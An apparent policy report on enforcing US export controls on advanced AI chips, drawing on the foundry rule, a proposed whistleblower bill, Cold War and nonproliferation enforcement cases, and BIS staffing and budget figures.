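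In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the foundry due diligence rule. Factories had relied heavily on what customers told them about a chip's performance. The rule requires them to presume that any processor made with 16- or 14-nanometre or more advanced technology is a controlled AI chip. A factory can overcome this presumption if a party that BIS trusts vouches for the chip.

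That party could be the designer, if BIS had "approved" it or it counted as "authorised". Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company could vouch that the finished chip had fewer than a set number of transistors. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, puts the limit at 30 to 40 billion, depending on the year and whether the chip includes high-bandwidth memory. A transistor count is harder to misrepresent than performance, because a factory can estimate it from the size of the die. Factories also had to vet their design customers and report on them to BIS.

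A Chinese designer such as Sophgo cannot be authorised, so its own word would no longer be enough. But the rule also covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI. CSIS notes that a factory may be unable to export a harmless chip if nobody suitable will vouch for it.

The foundry rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, so its effect became uncertain in May 2025, when the administration said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. If that requirement is not enforced, a factory could perhaps send advanced dies to an unapproved designer outside China without making the new checks. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, asked the government in August 2026 to settle the question. His letter acknowledged that factories had generally kept complying, Tom's Hardware reports.

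Under the November 2026 rule, a factory needs a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. According to National Law Review, the rule also restricts the use of transistor counts when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in China, another country of concern or one of the five countries with new licence requirements. Factories have to check the designer's location and its parent's headquarters separately, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the restriction just by opening a design office in Taiwan.

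A company could still hide behind a Taiwanese owner, while some legitimate designers will lose business. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli companies cannot be authorised, so any without BIS approval face immediate disruption.

### Reporting one's own violations

A company that discovers it has broken the rules can tell BIS before investigators find out. This is called voluntary self-disclosure, and under BIS's guidelines it generally halves the starting penalty.

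Exyte, a German engineering company, did so after its Shanghai subsidiary helped supply more than 800 items, worth about $2.85 million, to a factory belonging to SMIC, which is on the Entity List. The items included flowmeters and pressure transmitters, and were so ordinary that most customers in China could have bought them without a licence. Mondaq reports that Exyte settled for $1.5 million in January 2026, when the maximum penalty was more than $5 million.

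The maximum penalty was twice the value of the goods, or about $5.7 million, and Exyte paid roughly a quarter of that. If a company expected the maximum on being caught, disclosure on those terms would save money whenever the chance of being caught was above 26 per cent. But BIS might have asked for less. If it had asked for a penalty equal to the value of the goods, the chance would have to be above 53 per cent.

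Because of these sums, companies may keep quiet about violations that seem hard to detect. Disclosure also appeals only to companies that plan to stay in business, so a front company will not disclose. Companies that rented computing to Chinese customers before November 2026 may hesitate because disclosure could mean accepting BIS's disputed view that the rentals were already illegal.

A company is more likely to come forward if it fears that one of its own employees will do so first.

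### Paying informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give employees a financial reason to report violations. An informant whose original information led to penalties of more than $1 million could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. On the $252 million that Applied Materials paid, the award would be $25 million to $76 million.

According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would give BIS 120 days after enactment to set up a secure website for reports. If BIS found a report credible, it would have to open an investigation within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass employees for lawful reports, and informants could stay anonymous. Federal employees could not claim awards for doing their jobs.

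The money would come from a fund of penalties that BIS collects from violators, so Congress would not need to appropriate any. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which supports the bill, found that annual export penalties since fiscal 2011 had ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion, with a median of $29 million. It expects the fund to take one or two years to build up. It also warns that BIS would have a reason to seek unfair penalties if it could spend the fund on enforcement generally, and recommends limiting the fund to awards and programme costs.

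FinCEN already runs a similar programme for informants, but it covers money laundering and sanctions, and pays only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action. An employee who had reported Applied Materials would probably have received nothing, because BIS settled that case alone. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* describes a Justice Department pilot programme that also accepts reports about export violations.

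The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026 (Fang, 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, but Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) shows no vote by the full House. The bill could in principle be added to the annual defence bill, but Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) and Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) name three other chip bills as candidates and not this one. The whistleblower bill will lapse if the House does not act before January.

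### Would it work as well as the SEC's programme?

The bill copies a programme that Congress created in 2010 for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy credits the SEC's programme with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, though the SEC might have collected some of that money anyway by finding violations itself. The institute also cites research suggesting that the programme reduced fraud in financial reports and deterred insider trading, but accepts that few people have studied its effects.

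In fiscal 2021, three quarters of the SEC's informants had first reported the problem to their employer, although companies had feared that employees would go straight to the government. The SEC encourages this by rewarding people who report internally first, and BIS could do the same.

The programme should transfer best to large American companies. A compliance officer at a server builder can see orders, payments and emails that BIS would need months to obtain, and the company has enough money to pay a large penalty. People in other countries are also willing to help. The SEC has received reports from more than 130 countries, and the Singapore fraud case began with an anonymous tip.

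But much of the smuggling runs through small foreign resellers, and an award would depend on how much BIS could collect from them. Suppose an employee of a Malaysian reseller reports a $100 million diversion. BIS could impose a $200 million penalty, and a 20 per cent award would be worth $40 million if BIS collected the full penalty. The award would fall to $400,000 if BIS could collect only $2 million, and to zero if it could collect nothing. With a one in ten chance of success, a $400,000 award would be worth an average of $40,000 to an employee who risks a career by reporting.

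The legal protection is also weaker abroad. In 2014 a US appeals court ruled that the SEC programme's ban on retaliation did not protect a Taiwanese compliance officer at Siemens' Chinese subsidiary. Courts could read the chips bill the same way unless Congress clearly extended its protection overseas. Even then, an American court could do little for someone fired by a Malaysian company. An informant in China might also face prosecution for passing information to a foreign government.

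Congress could make foreign informants more likely to receive a reward by letting BIS pay them a share of the value of any chips that agents seize, even if no one pays a fine. In the Gatekeeper case, where agents recovered more than $30 million worth of chips, a 10 per cent reward would have been about $3 million. The institute also recommends adding criminal penalties to the fund, which as drafted would receive only BIS's civil penalties. Smugglers usually face criminal charges, so without that change the fund would gain little from many of the cases that insiders are best placed to expose.

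## What earlier export-control enforcement shows

An insider may also have exposed the best-known export violation of the Cold War, after his colleagues refused to pay for his silence. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The sale broke controls that the United States and its allies had run together for three decades.

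### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

The allies agreed those controls in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in 1950. Its members drew up lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and any member could veto an exception. But no treaty bound them, and CoCom could not punish a government that ignored the lists, as Wrubel (1989) explains in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*. CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000. Each government issued its own licences and caught its own violators.

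King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine agreed in April 1981 to sell four machines for carving propellers, for $17.4 million. Each stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could cut along nine axes at once. CoCom banned sales of machines with more than two axes. Toshiba Machine told MITI, Japan's trade ministry, that it was exporting a simpler model for a civilian site in Leningrad. Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled the cutting, and told Norwegian officials that the computers were for less advanced machinery. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines, passed off as drilling machines, for $10.7 million.

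The companies lied about the product but did not hide that it was going to the Soviet Union. MITI's inspectors did not question the application, and according to Wrubel, no Japanese official noticed that the exported machine was not the one on the permit. Engineers from Japan and Norway then made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the first four machines.

Accounts of the discovery differ, though both could be true. In the Japanese version, the Moscow manager of Wako Koeki, the small trading firm that had brought the parties together, demanded money in December 1985 and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues.

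Even after the United States learned of the sale, it needed Japan to agree to investigate. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, dates the first American protest to the first half of 1986, when most of the machines had been running for more than a year. Japan denied the sale, and in December it rejected stronger evidence, relying on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation soon after the United States raised the case at a CoCom meeting in January 1987, but Japan waited until American newspapers had reported the story that spring.

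By then Japan's three-year time limit for prosecuting the machine sales had expired. Prosecutors had to rely on later supplies of parts and software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen (about $15,700), less than 0.1 per cent of the price of the eight machines, and gave two managers suspended prison sentences.

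Other penalties cost far more. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and King's College London puts the lost trade at over $100 million. The two most senior executives of Toshiba Machine's parent, Toshiba Corporation, resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. In August 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg trading company for three years, and stopped federal agencies from buying from their parent companies.

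Toshiba Corporation said it had known nothing about the sales. The Christian Science Monitor reported that lawyers hired by the corporation found that top managers at Toshiba Machine had knowingly approved them. The lawyers also described stifled whistle-blowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. A reward for informants might have exposed the sales earlier, but only if someone outside Japan had been ready to act on the report.

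Japan then changed its system quickly. About three years after the scandal broke, Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm, studied the reforms and described them in detail.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MITI staff working on export licences and strategic trade | 40 | 103 |
| Longest prison sentence | 3 years | 5 years |
| Time limit for prosecution | 3 years | 5 years |
| Longest ban on exporting | 1 year | 3 years |
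| Largest fine | 1 million yen or 3 times the shipment's value | 2 million yen or 5 times the shipment's value |
| Attempted violations | Not punishable under the export law | Punishable |

The new law also gave MITI clear authority to restrict exports for security reasons. A Tokyo court had ruled in 1969 that MITI lacked this authority, but exporters had kept complying. Nearly 2,200 companies set up internal control programmes, and MITI had approved about 700 of them by the time of the study. Norway, with only six licensing officials, planned to increase its staff by about half and to extend its time limit from two years to ten.

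Japan's response supports the usual lesson that allies enforce controls only under American pressure. Japan twice turned down private protests and acted once the story was public and Congress was threatening Toshiba's American sales. Norway fits the lesson less well, because it began investigating before the newspapers had the story. The reforms brought more staff and longer sentences, but this does not show that fewer machines reached Moscow, and the Soviet bloc collapsed before the new system had a long test.

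Punishing two companies also did little to address a wider trade. Norwegian police found that, over ten years, French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, only West Germany responded to Norway's requests for help, and officials at Norway's trade ministry had destroyed important documents. In September 1987, President Reagan argued that the problem was broader than the two firms Congress wanted to punish (Reagan Library, 1987).

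The older sales also make the damage hard to measure. Estimates of the harm to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports that American officials contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the Toshiba machines arrived, and that Toshiba claimed the Soviets already had comparable French equipment. A high estimate helped those who wanted money for submarines. The CIA officer writes that many people in the Defense Department leaked intelligence on the case to help secure that money.

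His account is most useful on how officials handled intelligence that fell short of proof. In August 1987 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency found strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation itself had supplied microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe. The Japanese government denied it. One senior Defense official complained that the CIA should report only what it could prove in court. State Department officials had earlier bypassed their own intelligence bureau to get evidence to the Japanese government faster. Once Congress began using the evidence to argue for sanctions, the same officials insisted that every agency agree on the analysis first, which they knew would take longer. Bringing the agencies together would not have prevented this delay, because the officials who slowed the analysis already had the information.

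### Operation Exodus and the fight between Customs and Commerce

The United States also tried to stop illegal shipments from its own ports. In 1981 the Customs Service, then part of the Treasury, launched Operation Exodus to intercept them. The Defense Department supplied $28 million in emergency money. By August 1983 the operation had 292 full-time staff at 43 locations.

The Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *Export Administration Act of 1983* (1984), shows that Customs detained 2,481 of 9.9 million export shipments in fiscal 1982 and seized 765. Customs released more than two thirds of the shipments it detained. It said that it had detained fewer than three in every 10,000 shipments, and that it referred each detained shipment to Commerce within 24 hours and passed on the answer within another 24. Those times exclude how long Commerce took to decide, which would have mattered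 more to exporters.

The seizures were weaker evidence than they looked. Lionel Olmer, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told the senators that virtually all seizures under the dual-use export law resulted from exporters' mistakes, such as misclassifying goods or not realising they needed a licence. The goods were going to legitimate users, and Customs released them once the exporter had a licence. Olmer had a reason to play down Exodus, because the hearing was on a bill to transfer his department's enforcement work to Customs. But the Treasury's own witness conceded that when the operation began, large numbers of shipments had broken the rules unintentionally.

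The rules themselves caused some of this trouble. Speak & Spell, a Texas Instruments toy, was under export controls because it contained a microprocessor, according to an industry group cited in the Los Angeles Times article *‘Russians Sweating’* (1985). A port officer could hardly know which of the thousands of products containing chips needed a licence.

Exodus did better when agents followed a lead. They tracked a sonar device from New Hampshire through Norway and Sweden to Osaka, where Japanese officers seized it. In another case, they found a computer on a Mexico-to-Amsterdam flight that stopped in Houston, and sent its container on to Moscow filled with sand. Customs and Commerce also broke up a ring that had shipped more than $8 million of equipment to the Soviet Union through dummy companies in California and West Germany.

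By April 1985 Customs had seized nearly 4,000 shipments worth more than $250 million. The head of Customs, William von Raab, said the Soviets had once carried technology off by the truckload and now used shopping bags. He gave no estimate of the total trade, so the seizures can't confirm that smuggling had shrunk. Prices are better evidence, because Soviet-bloc buyers routinely paid three times the market value, more than the one and a half to two times that Epoch AI reports for smuggled AI chips. But without prices from before 1981, nobody can tell how much of that premium Exodus caused.

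Customs and Commerce also counted some of the same successes. Customs made 493 seizures under the dual-use law between July 1982 and January 1983, but in 164 of those cases Commerce agents had found the violation and asked Customs to seize the goods. Adding the agencies' published totals would count those 164 seizures twice.

In 1985, Congress tried to divide export-control enforcement between Customs and Commerce. It gave Customs the lead at ports and borders and in investigations abroad. Commerce kept its enforcement powers elsewhere in the United States, as well as its authority to impose civil penalties and carry out end-use checks overseas. The law also required the two agencies to share licensing and enforcement information.

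GAO (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the division had created new disputes. Customs treated a freight forwarder's warehouse as equivalent to a port, while Commerce said only actual ports counted. The disagreement mattered because Commerce could detain goods but could not start forfeiture proceedings, so it needed Customs to take over its seizures. In one case the handover took more than seven months. In another, Customs confirmed its refusal to take over the seizure two years after Commerce had detained the shipment.

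The problems were worse in investigations abroad. In May 1992 Commerce asked Customs to agree to Commerce agents travelling overseas. Customs refused and asked for the leads instead. Commerce then went directly to American embassies, Customs complained to the State Department, and the State Department withdrew the agents' permission to travel. Late that year the agencies agreed to pursue the cases together. Commerce officials said the criminal phases of the cases would already have been over without the dispute.

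Customs had also been asking for full access to Commerce's licensing database since the early 1980s. Its officers could confirm a licence number, but had to file a separate request for a company's history. Commerce objected to full access because of the cost, the load on its computers and its duty to keep the data confidential. The agencies did not settle the dispute until September 1993, when they also signed an agreement on foreign investigations. Between 1981 and 1992, they had worked together on only 21 of the 108 export cases that the Justice Department classed as significant.

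Neither Customs nor Commerce was clearly better at investigating. Most of the Justice Department lawyers whom GAO interviewed saw no real difference in the quality of their cases, and Justice accepted about a third of the referrals from each. Customs had far more agents, about 3,000 to Commerce's 66, but it also fought drug smuggling and could move agents off export cases when its priorities changed. As controls on the former Soviet bloc loosened, Customs' combined arrests, indictments and convictions under the dual-use law fell from 92 in fiscal 1990 to 18 in fiscal 1992, while Commerce's fell from 20 to 14.

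GAO recommended that Congress either monitor the shared system closely or give Customs the criminal cases. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented. The 2018 export law let Commerce's agents investigate abroad as well. This removed one cause of the old dispute, but it left two agencies able to pursue the same suspect in the same country.

### Nuclear procurement networks

Intelligence agencies and prosecutors also had conflicting aims in the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company where he worked. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the kind that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. He used the designs to build Pakistan's enrichment programme, buying many of the parts from European companies. From the late 1980s he and his suppliers sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

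The United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and this helped to protect Pakistan's nuclear programme. American presidents certified every year from 1985 to 1989 that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because officials had not served the summons properly.

British and American intelligence later penetrated his network and watched it for several years. According to a British official review published in 2004, analysts had seen signs by April 2000 that the network was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer thought to be Libya. Waiting helped the agencies map suppliers in several countries. But Libya later told international inspectors that it had received nuclear weapon design documents in late 2001 or early 2002, while the agencies were still watching.

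In October 2003, at American and British request, the German owner of a cargo ship, the BBC China, diverted it to an Italian port, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Two months later, Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programme. The seizure probably contributed to that decision, but it was not the only cause, because Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March 2003. The officials missed another container of parts on the ship, which reached Libya in March 2004. The Libyans reported it themselves.

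A Malaysian factory had made many of the parts. The company said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysia had no general law controlling such exports at the time. It passed one in 2010, the Strategic Trade Act, which it now uses for AI chips.

Prosecutors achieved much less than the intelligence agencies. Pakistan pardoned Khan and never let American investigators question him. Swiss authorities pursued Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, engineers who had supplied the network and had also helped the CIA. In 2007 the Swiss government destroyed many of the files, saying that they included weapon designs too dangerous to keep. The case ended in 2012 with a negotiated settlement that sent none of the three back to prison. The Tinners' help had been valuable, but it left prosecutors with little of the evidence and with defendants who had worked for an allied government.

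Agents combined the two kinds of work better in a smaller case. In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in South Africa, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps, electrical switches that can be used to break up kidney stones or detonate a nuclear weapon. He said they were for a hospital in Soweto, though a hospital would normally need only a few. After an anonymous tip, American agents persuaded the manufacturer to disable the first 66 before shipping them. The agents followed the shipment through South Africa to Pakistan, then arrested Karni when he flew to Colorado. He pleaded guilty and received three years in prison. The Pakistani buyer never stood trial. The agents could let the shipment go because losing track of disabled parts would have done little harm.

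### Moving satellites to the munitions rules

Congress has also tried to strengthen export controls by changing which department administers them. The State Department licenses weapons under the US Munitions List, whose rules can also cover items with equivalent performance capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. By 1996 the Clinton administration had moved commercial communications satellites from that list to the Commerce Department's more flexible one.

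American companies were then launching satellites on Chinese rockets. Two launches failed, in 1995 and 1996, and engineers from Hughes and Loral, which had built the satellites, helped to find out why. The government accused the companies of giving China, without the required licences, advice that could improve its missiles. In 1998 Congress ordered export licensing for satellites and their parts returned to the State Department from March 1999. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, part of which it could spend on its own compliance. Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million in 2003.

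Transferring satellites to State Department control was poorly suited to the problem. Nobody had smuggled a satellite, and the advice at issue would have needed a State Department licence whichever agency's control list covered the satellites. Congress nevertheless applied the stricter rules to small components and to every sale, including sales to close allies.

Manufacturers said this drove customers to Europe. The American share of satellite manufacturing revenue did fall, from about three fifths in the late 1990s to about two fifths in the mid-2000s, according to industry figures. Thales Alenia Space, a European company, sold satellites advertised as free of American parts covered by the munitions rules, and China launched several of them. But demand for satellites had also slumped after the telecoms crash of 2000, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. Buyers rarely explain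 publicly why they chose a supplier, so the fall in market share gives only an upper limit on the damage.

The restriction was also hard to enforce on parts. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American electronics company, agreed to pay $8 million after treating controlled components as if they needed no State Department licence. Some had ended up in the satellites that supposedly contained no American parts. A foreign manufacturer had based a product line on a supplier's incorrect classification of its goods, much as a server maker relies on what a reseller tells it.

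A joint study by the Defense and State Departments concluded in 2012 that the government could safely return export control of most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department. Congress agreed in January 2013 but kept the ban on sending them to China. The change took effect in 2014, about 15 years after the overbroad rule it reversed.

### Controls on Russia after 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and more than 30 other countries restricted exports of electronics and many other goods to Russia. Investigators kept finding recently made Western chips in Russian missiles and drones. Many were ordinary parts that cost a few dollars and came from distributors with thousands of customers.

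The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan could not watch every product, so they agreed on a Common High Priority List. By 2024 it covered 50 customs codes, with the integrated circuits that Russia needed most in the top tier. The codes are the same worldwide, so a customs officer in Kazakhstan or a compliance clerk at a Turkish bank could use the list without understanding the technology. BIS and FinCEN sent American banks alerts about the same goods and about new companies that had begun trading in them after the invasion.

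Pressure on banks increased in December 2023, when an executive order allowed the Treasury to cut foreign banks off from the dollar if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Banks in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China began delaying or refusing payments from Russia. China's monthly exports of listed goods to Russia fell from more than $600 million that December to about half that within a few months, according to analysts who used Chinese customs data. Some of the fall may be seasonal, and some traders probably switched to smaller banks or to middlemen in other countries.

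Transit countries responded to threats and visits. Kazakhstan began tracking goods online in April 2023, and Turkey later used its customs system to block some re-exports of American goods. As each country tightened its controls, trade moved to others. Much of it settled in China and Hong Kong, where Western governments had the least influence.

The measured effect of export controls on Russia depends on whether imports are counted by value or by quantity. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that the value of Russia's imports of the most important battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 was only about 10 per cent below its level before the invasion. Economists at the Bank of Finland later found that China's prices for controlled goods rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, against 9 per cent for other buyers, which suggests that quantities fell by more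 than values.

If import value falls by 10 per cent while prices rise by 87 per cent, quantity falls by about half (0.9 ÷ 1.87 = 0.48). This is only an illustration, because the two estimates cover different years and suppliers, but it shows how far import values can understate the effect. But customs prices can also rise because buyers choose better models, and neither estimate includes shipments smuggled under a false code.

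### Which lessons apply to AI chips

Enforcing controls on AI chips has some advantages that Exodus lacked. Customs officers in the 1980s had to judge thousands of kinds of goods, many of them harmless. Only a few dozen models of advanced AI chip are in wide use, and a handful of companies design them. An officer who opens a box can compare the model with a short list and ask the manufacturer about the serial number. Detentions should therefore produce fewer false alarms, if somebody answers the officer's question quickly.

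Finding the right box is harder. The nine-axis machines in the Toshiba case cost about $20 per kilogram. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kilograms and, at the price in the Lui case, costs about $280,000, or more than $2,000 per kilogram. A smuggler can put a valuable order on an ordinary passenger flight. The results of Exodus suggest that random cargo searches would be a poor use of officers, and that most of their work should start from a lead about a buyer or seller.

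MITI licensed a milling machine based on its description, and nobody checked the description against the machine. That mistake is still easy to make. An officer who read only the paperwork would have let the Gatekeeper "adapters" through. Inspectors at a data centre can do better than MITI could, because they can verify a running chip's identity from the chip itself, which isn't possible with a milling machine. Officers at an airport still have to rely on labels because the chips are switched off.

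The priority list used against Russia would only partly work for AI chips. It worked across languages and agencies because each customs code on it covered goods that mattered. Customs codes do not separate servers with restricted chips from other servers, so a shared list of model numbers would suit AI chips better. Pressure on banks should work well for AI chips, because orders are large and sellers often want dollars. A $50 million payment from a new company is much easier to notice than the payments of a few thousand dollars that bought parts for Russian drones.

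Higher prices should also reduce purchases of AI chips more than they reduced purchases of weapons parts. If a missile contains 100 chips that cost $10 each, an 87 per cent price rise adds $870 to a weapon worth perhaps a million dollars, and the army still buys it. For a data centre, 10,000 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, and a 50 per cent black-market premium would add $150 million. Some buyers would pay that, but others would buy fewer chips, rent them abroad or turn to Huawei.

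An interception can set back a nuclear programme more than a chip buyer, because a centrifuge plant needs many specialised parts and a missing one can hold up the whole plant. AI chips arrive as finished products, so if agents seize half of a shipment, the buyer can still use the other half. Enforcement therefore reduces China's computing power roughly in proportion to the chips it stops. Missing a pallet of chips is also a small loss compared with missing a set of bomb designs, which may be irreversible, so agencies can concentrate on the largest chip networks and let some small smugglers through.

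The same difference affects how long agents should watch a network before stopping it. Agents could disable Karni's switches and let them travel. Disabling thousands of AI chips without the buyer noticing would be difficult, because a buyer paying tens of millions of dollars will test them first, as the Gatekeeper buyers tried to do. Every month of watching may therefore deliver working chips. Agencies can estimate how many and set a limit in advance, beyond which BIS restricts the buyer even if the criminal case is unfinished. No agency appears to have set such a limit for Megaspeed.

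Late enforcement is more useful for chips than it was for milling machines. Toshiba's eight machines could make propellers for decades, so catching the company after delivery could not undo the damage. AI chips lose much of their value within several years as better ones appear, and a company that wants to keep up must go on buying. Blocking its next order therefore helps even if the last one can't be recovered. But the kind of time limit that ruined the Japanese prosecution also threatens chip cases. By the time agents arrested Lui, two or three of the five years allowed for prosecution had passed.

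The United States has more legal reach over AI chips than it had over Japanese machine tools, but it still needs foreign governments to do most of the enforcement. Japan tightened its controls in 1987 partly because Congress could threaten its large sales to American consumers. Malaysia and Singapore want chips for their own data centres, so the United States can press them more directly through export licences. Restricting licences harshly would punish honest buyers along with smugglers, and Singapore's complaints suggest that sharing evidence might win more cooperation and do less harm.

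The lesson of the 1980s agency dispute applies almost unchanged to AI chips, because the dispute had little to do with the goods. Customs and Commerce had competent agents and a law that required them to share information, but they spent about a decade arguing over a database. The US government has since set up joint bodies, including the Export Enforcement Coordination Center and the Disruptive Technology Strike Force. Yet Singapore was four months into its own investigation before it learned that American agents were interested in Megaspeed. An instruction to cooperate needs a deadline for answering requests and an official who can resolve the dispute when an agency refuses, neither of which the 1985 law provided.

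The satellite rules are the weakest analogy. Satellite buyers could turn to established European manufacturers, whereas American companies design nearly all the best AI chips. Foreign customers would find it much harder to switch suppliers, at least for the next few years. But they have more reason to look for alternatives as licensing spreads to Malaysia, Brazil and other countries, and Chinese manufacturers have a strong incentive to offer them. The satellite dispute lasted so long partly because both sides based their arguments on market shares, which had several causes. Commerce could avoid a repeat by recording, from the start of the November 2026 rule, how long each licence takes and which refused or delayed customers buy from someone else.

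## Which agency should lead, and with what staff and money

The Commerce Department had only 66 export enforcement agents when it was fighting Customs over which agency should investigate abroad. By December 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about 150 agents and 40 analysts, according to *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (Axelrod, 2024). Axelrod compared that staff with the more than 32 million dual-use exports in 2021. That is almost 170,000 exports for each agent or analyst.

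BIS can gain little more by choosing its cases better. In fiscal 2024 more than 85 per cent of its cases involved a technology, user or use on its priority list, up from 70 per cent. Dropping the rest would cut its caseload by less than 15 per cent. BIS could move agents working on Russian and Iranian networks to AI chips, but those networks would then get less attention.

### What Congress has granted

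Congress has raised the bureau's budget, though by less than the administration wanted. At a February 2026 hearing, David Peters, Axelrod's successor, said the bureau's fiscal 2025 funding was about $191 million, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. The administration asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, as Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported. Congress approved $235 million, an increase of $44 million rather than the $112 million increase requested.

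The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that this would raise enforcement spending from $122 million to $301 million and enforcement posts from 299 to 669. Torres Trade Law put enforcement spending at about $255 million, perhaps because it counted overheads differently.

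In November, Senate Republicans drafted a bill that would give BIS $414.2 million, enough to cover 83 per cent of the requested increase (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). But no fiscal 2027 spending bill had passed the Senate by late November (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). A temporary law funds the government at roughly 2026 levels until 11 December, and the White House budget office has prepared for another that would run to 31 March (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026).

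Half the fiscal year would then be over before BIS could spend any increase, unless Congress made an exception, as the White House wants for NASA's Moon programme. New agents also need months of training, so few would be running cases before 2028. The Democrats who take over Congress in January would settle the final amount. They may well support more staff, since Democrats at the February hearing complained that BIS had too few.

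### What the new staff would do

The request would pay for 290 special agents, 57 analysts, 38 engineers and about 40 more officials abroad. Agents interview witnesses, work undercover and carry out searches. Analysts choose which shipments and companies to look into. According to Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), the engineers would serve as expert witnesses in criminal trials. Kessler also wants them to work out whether an item needed a licence, which BIS has to establish in every case.

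BIS would get about five new agents for each new analyst, compared with fewer than four agents per analyst in 2024. That shift makes sense if agents already have more leads than they can follow, as Kessler says they do. But the Gatekeeper case is a reason to put more of the money into analysis, because more analysts, or better software for the current ones, might have spotted the false export declarations before a person led agents to the chips.

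The number of officials abroad is uncertain. At the February hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had "only 11 export control officers" conducting checks overseas. In July, Kessler said that 25 enforcement officials worked abroad and that the request would bring the number to 65. The figures may differ because some of the 25 posts were vacant in February, or because some of the officials do other work.

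The difference affects how many checks the money would buy. Export control officers made about 88 per cent of the 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. That is about 147 checks per officer if 11 officers did the work, or about 65 if 25 did. At those rates, 65 officers could make between 4,200 and 9,600 checks a year, but these would have to cover every kind of controlled product. Inspecting ten million AI chips at the rate Aarne and Grunewald propose would alone take 8,400 visits, so BIS would probably still need private auditors.

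None of the new money is meant to shorten the queue for licences, as Sheppard Mullin point out. The November 2026 rule will lengthen that queue by adding new licence requirements. Licensing officers are among the few people who see a buyer's explanation of a purchase before the chips leave. If they have to rush, agents will have more diversions to investigate later.

Peters has also asked Congress to extend the time limit for bringing export cases from five years to ten, matching the limit for most sanctions cases. That would let BIS finish some cases that it now lacks the staff to complete in time. It would not get chips back, and agents with ten years to bring a case would have less reason to hurry.

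### Would the agents pay for themselves?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House panel in April that new enforcement agents would cover their cost through higher fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). He estimated that agents bring in three to ten times their cost each year. The budget request puts the cost of the new agents and the extra officers abroad at $151.9 million, so by his estimate they would need to bring in between $456 million and $1.5 billion a year. BIS counted $324 million in penalties from all its cases in 2025.

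That total was unusually high. Kessler contrasted it with $16 million in 2024, which explains the "eighteen-fold increase" that the Commerce and Justice Departments advertised in November without giving figures. The comparison leaves out the Seagate penalty of 2023. Penalties in 2024 fell far short of costs. The defence-related part of the budget alone allotted $54.7 million to export enforcement that year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

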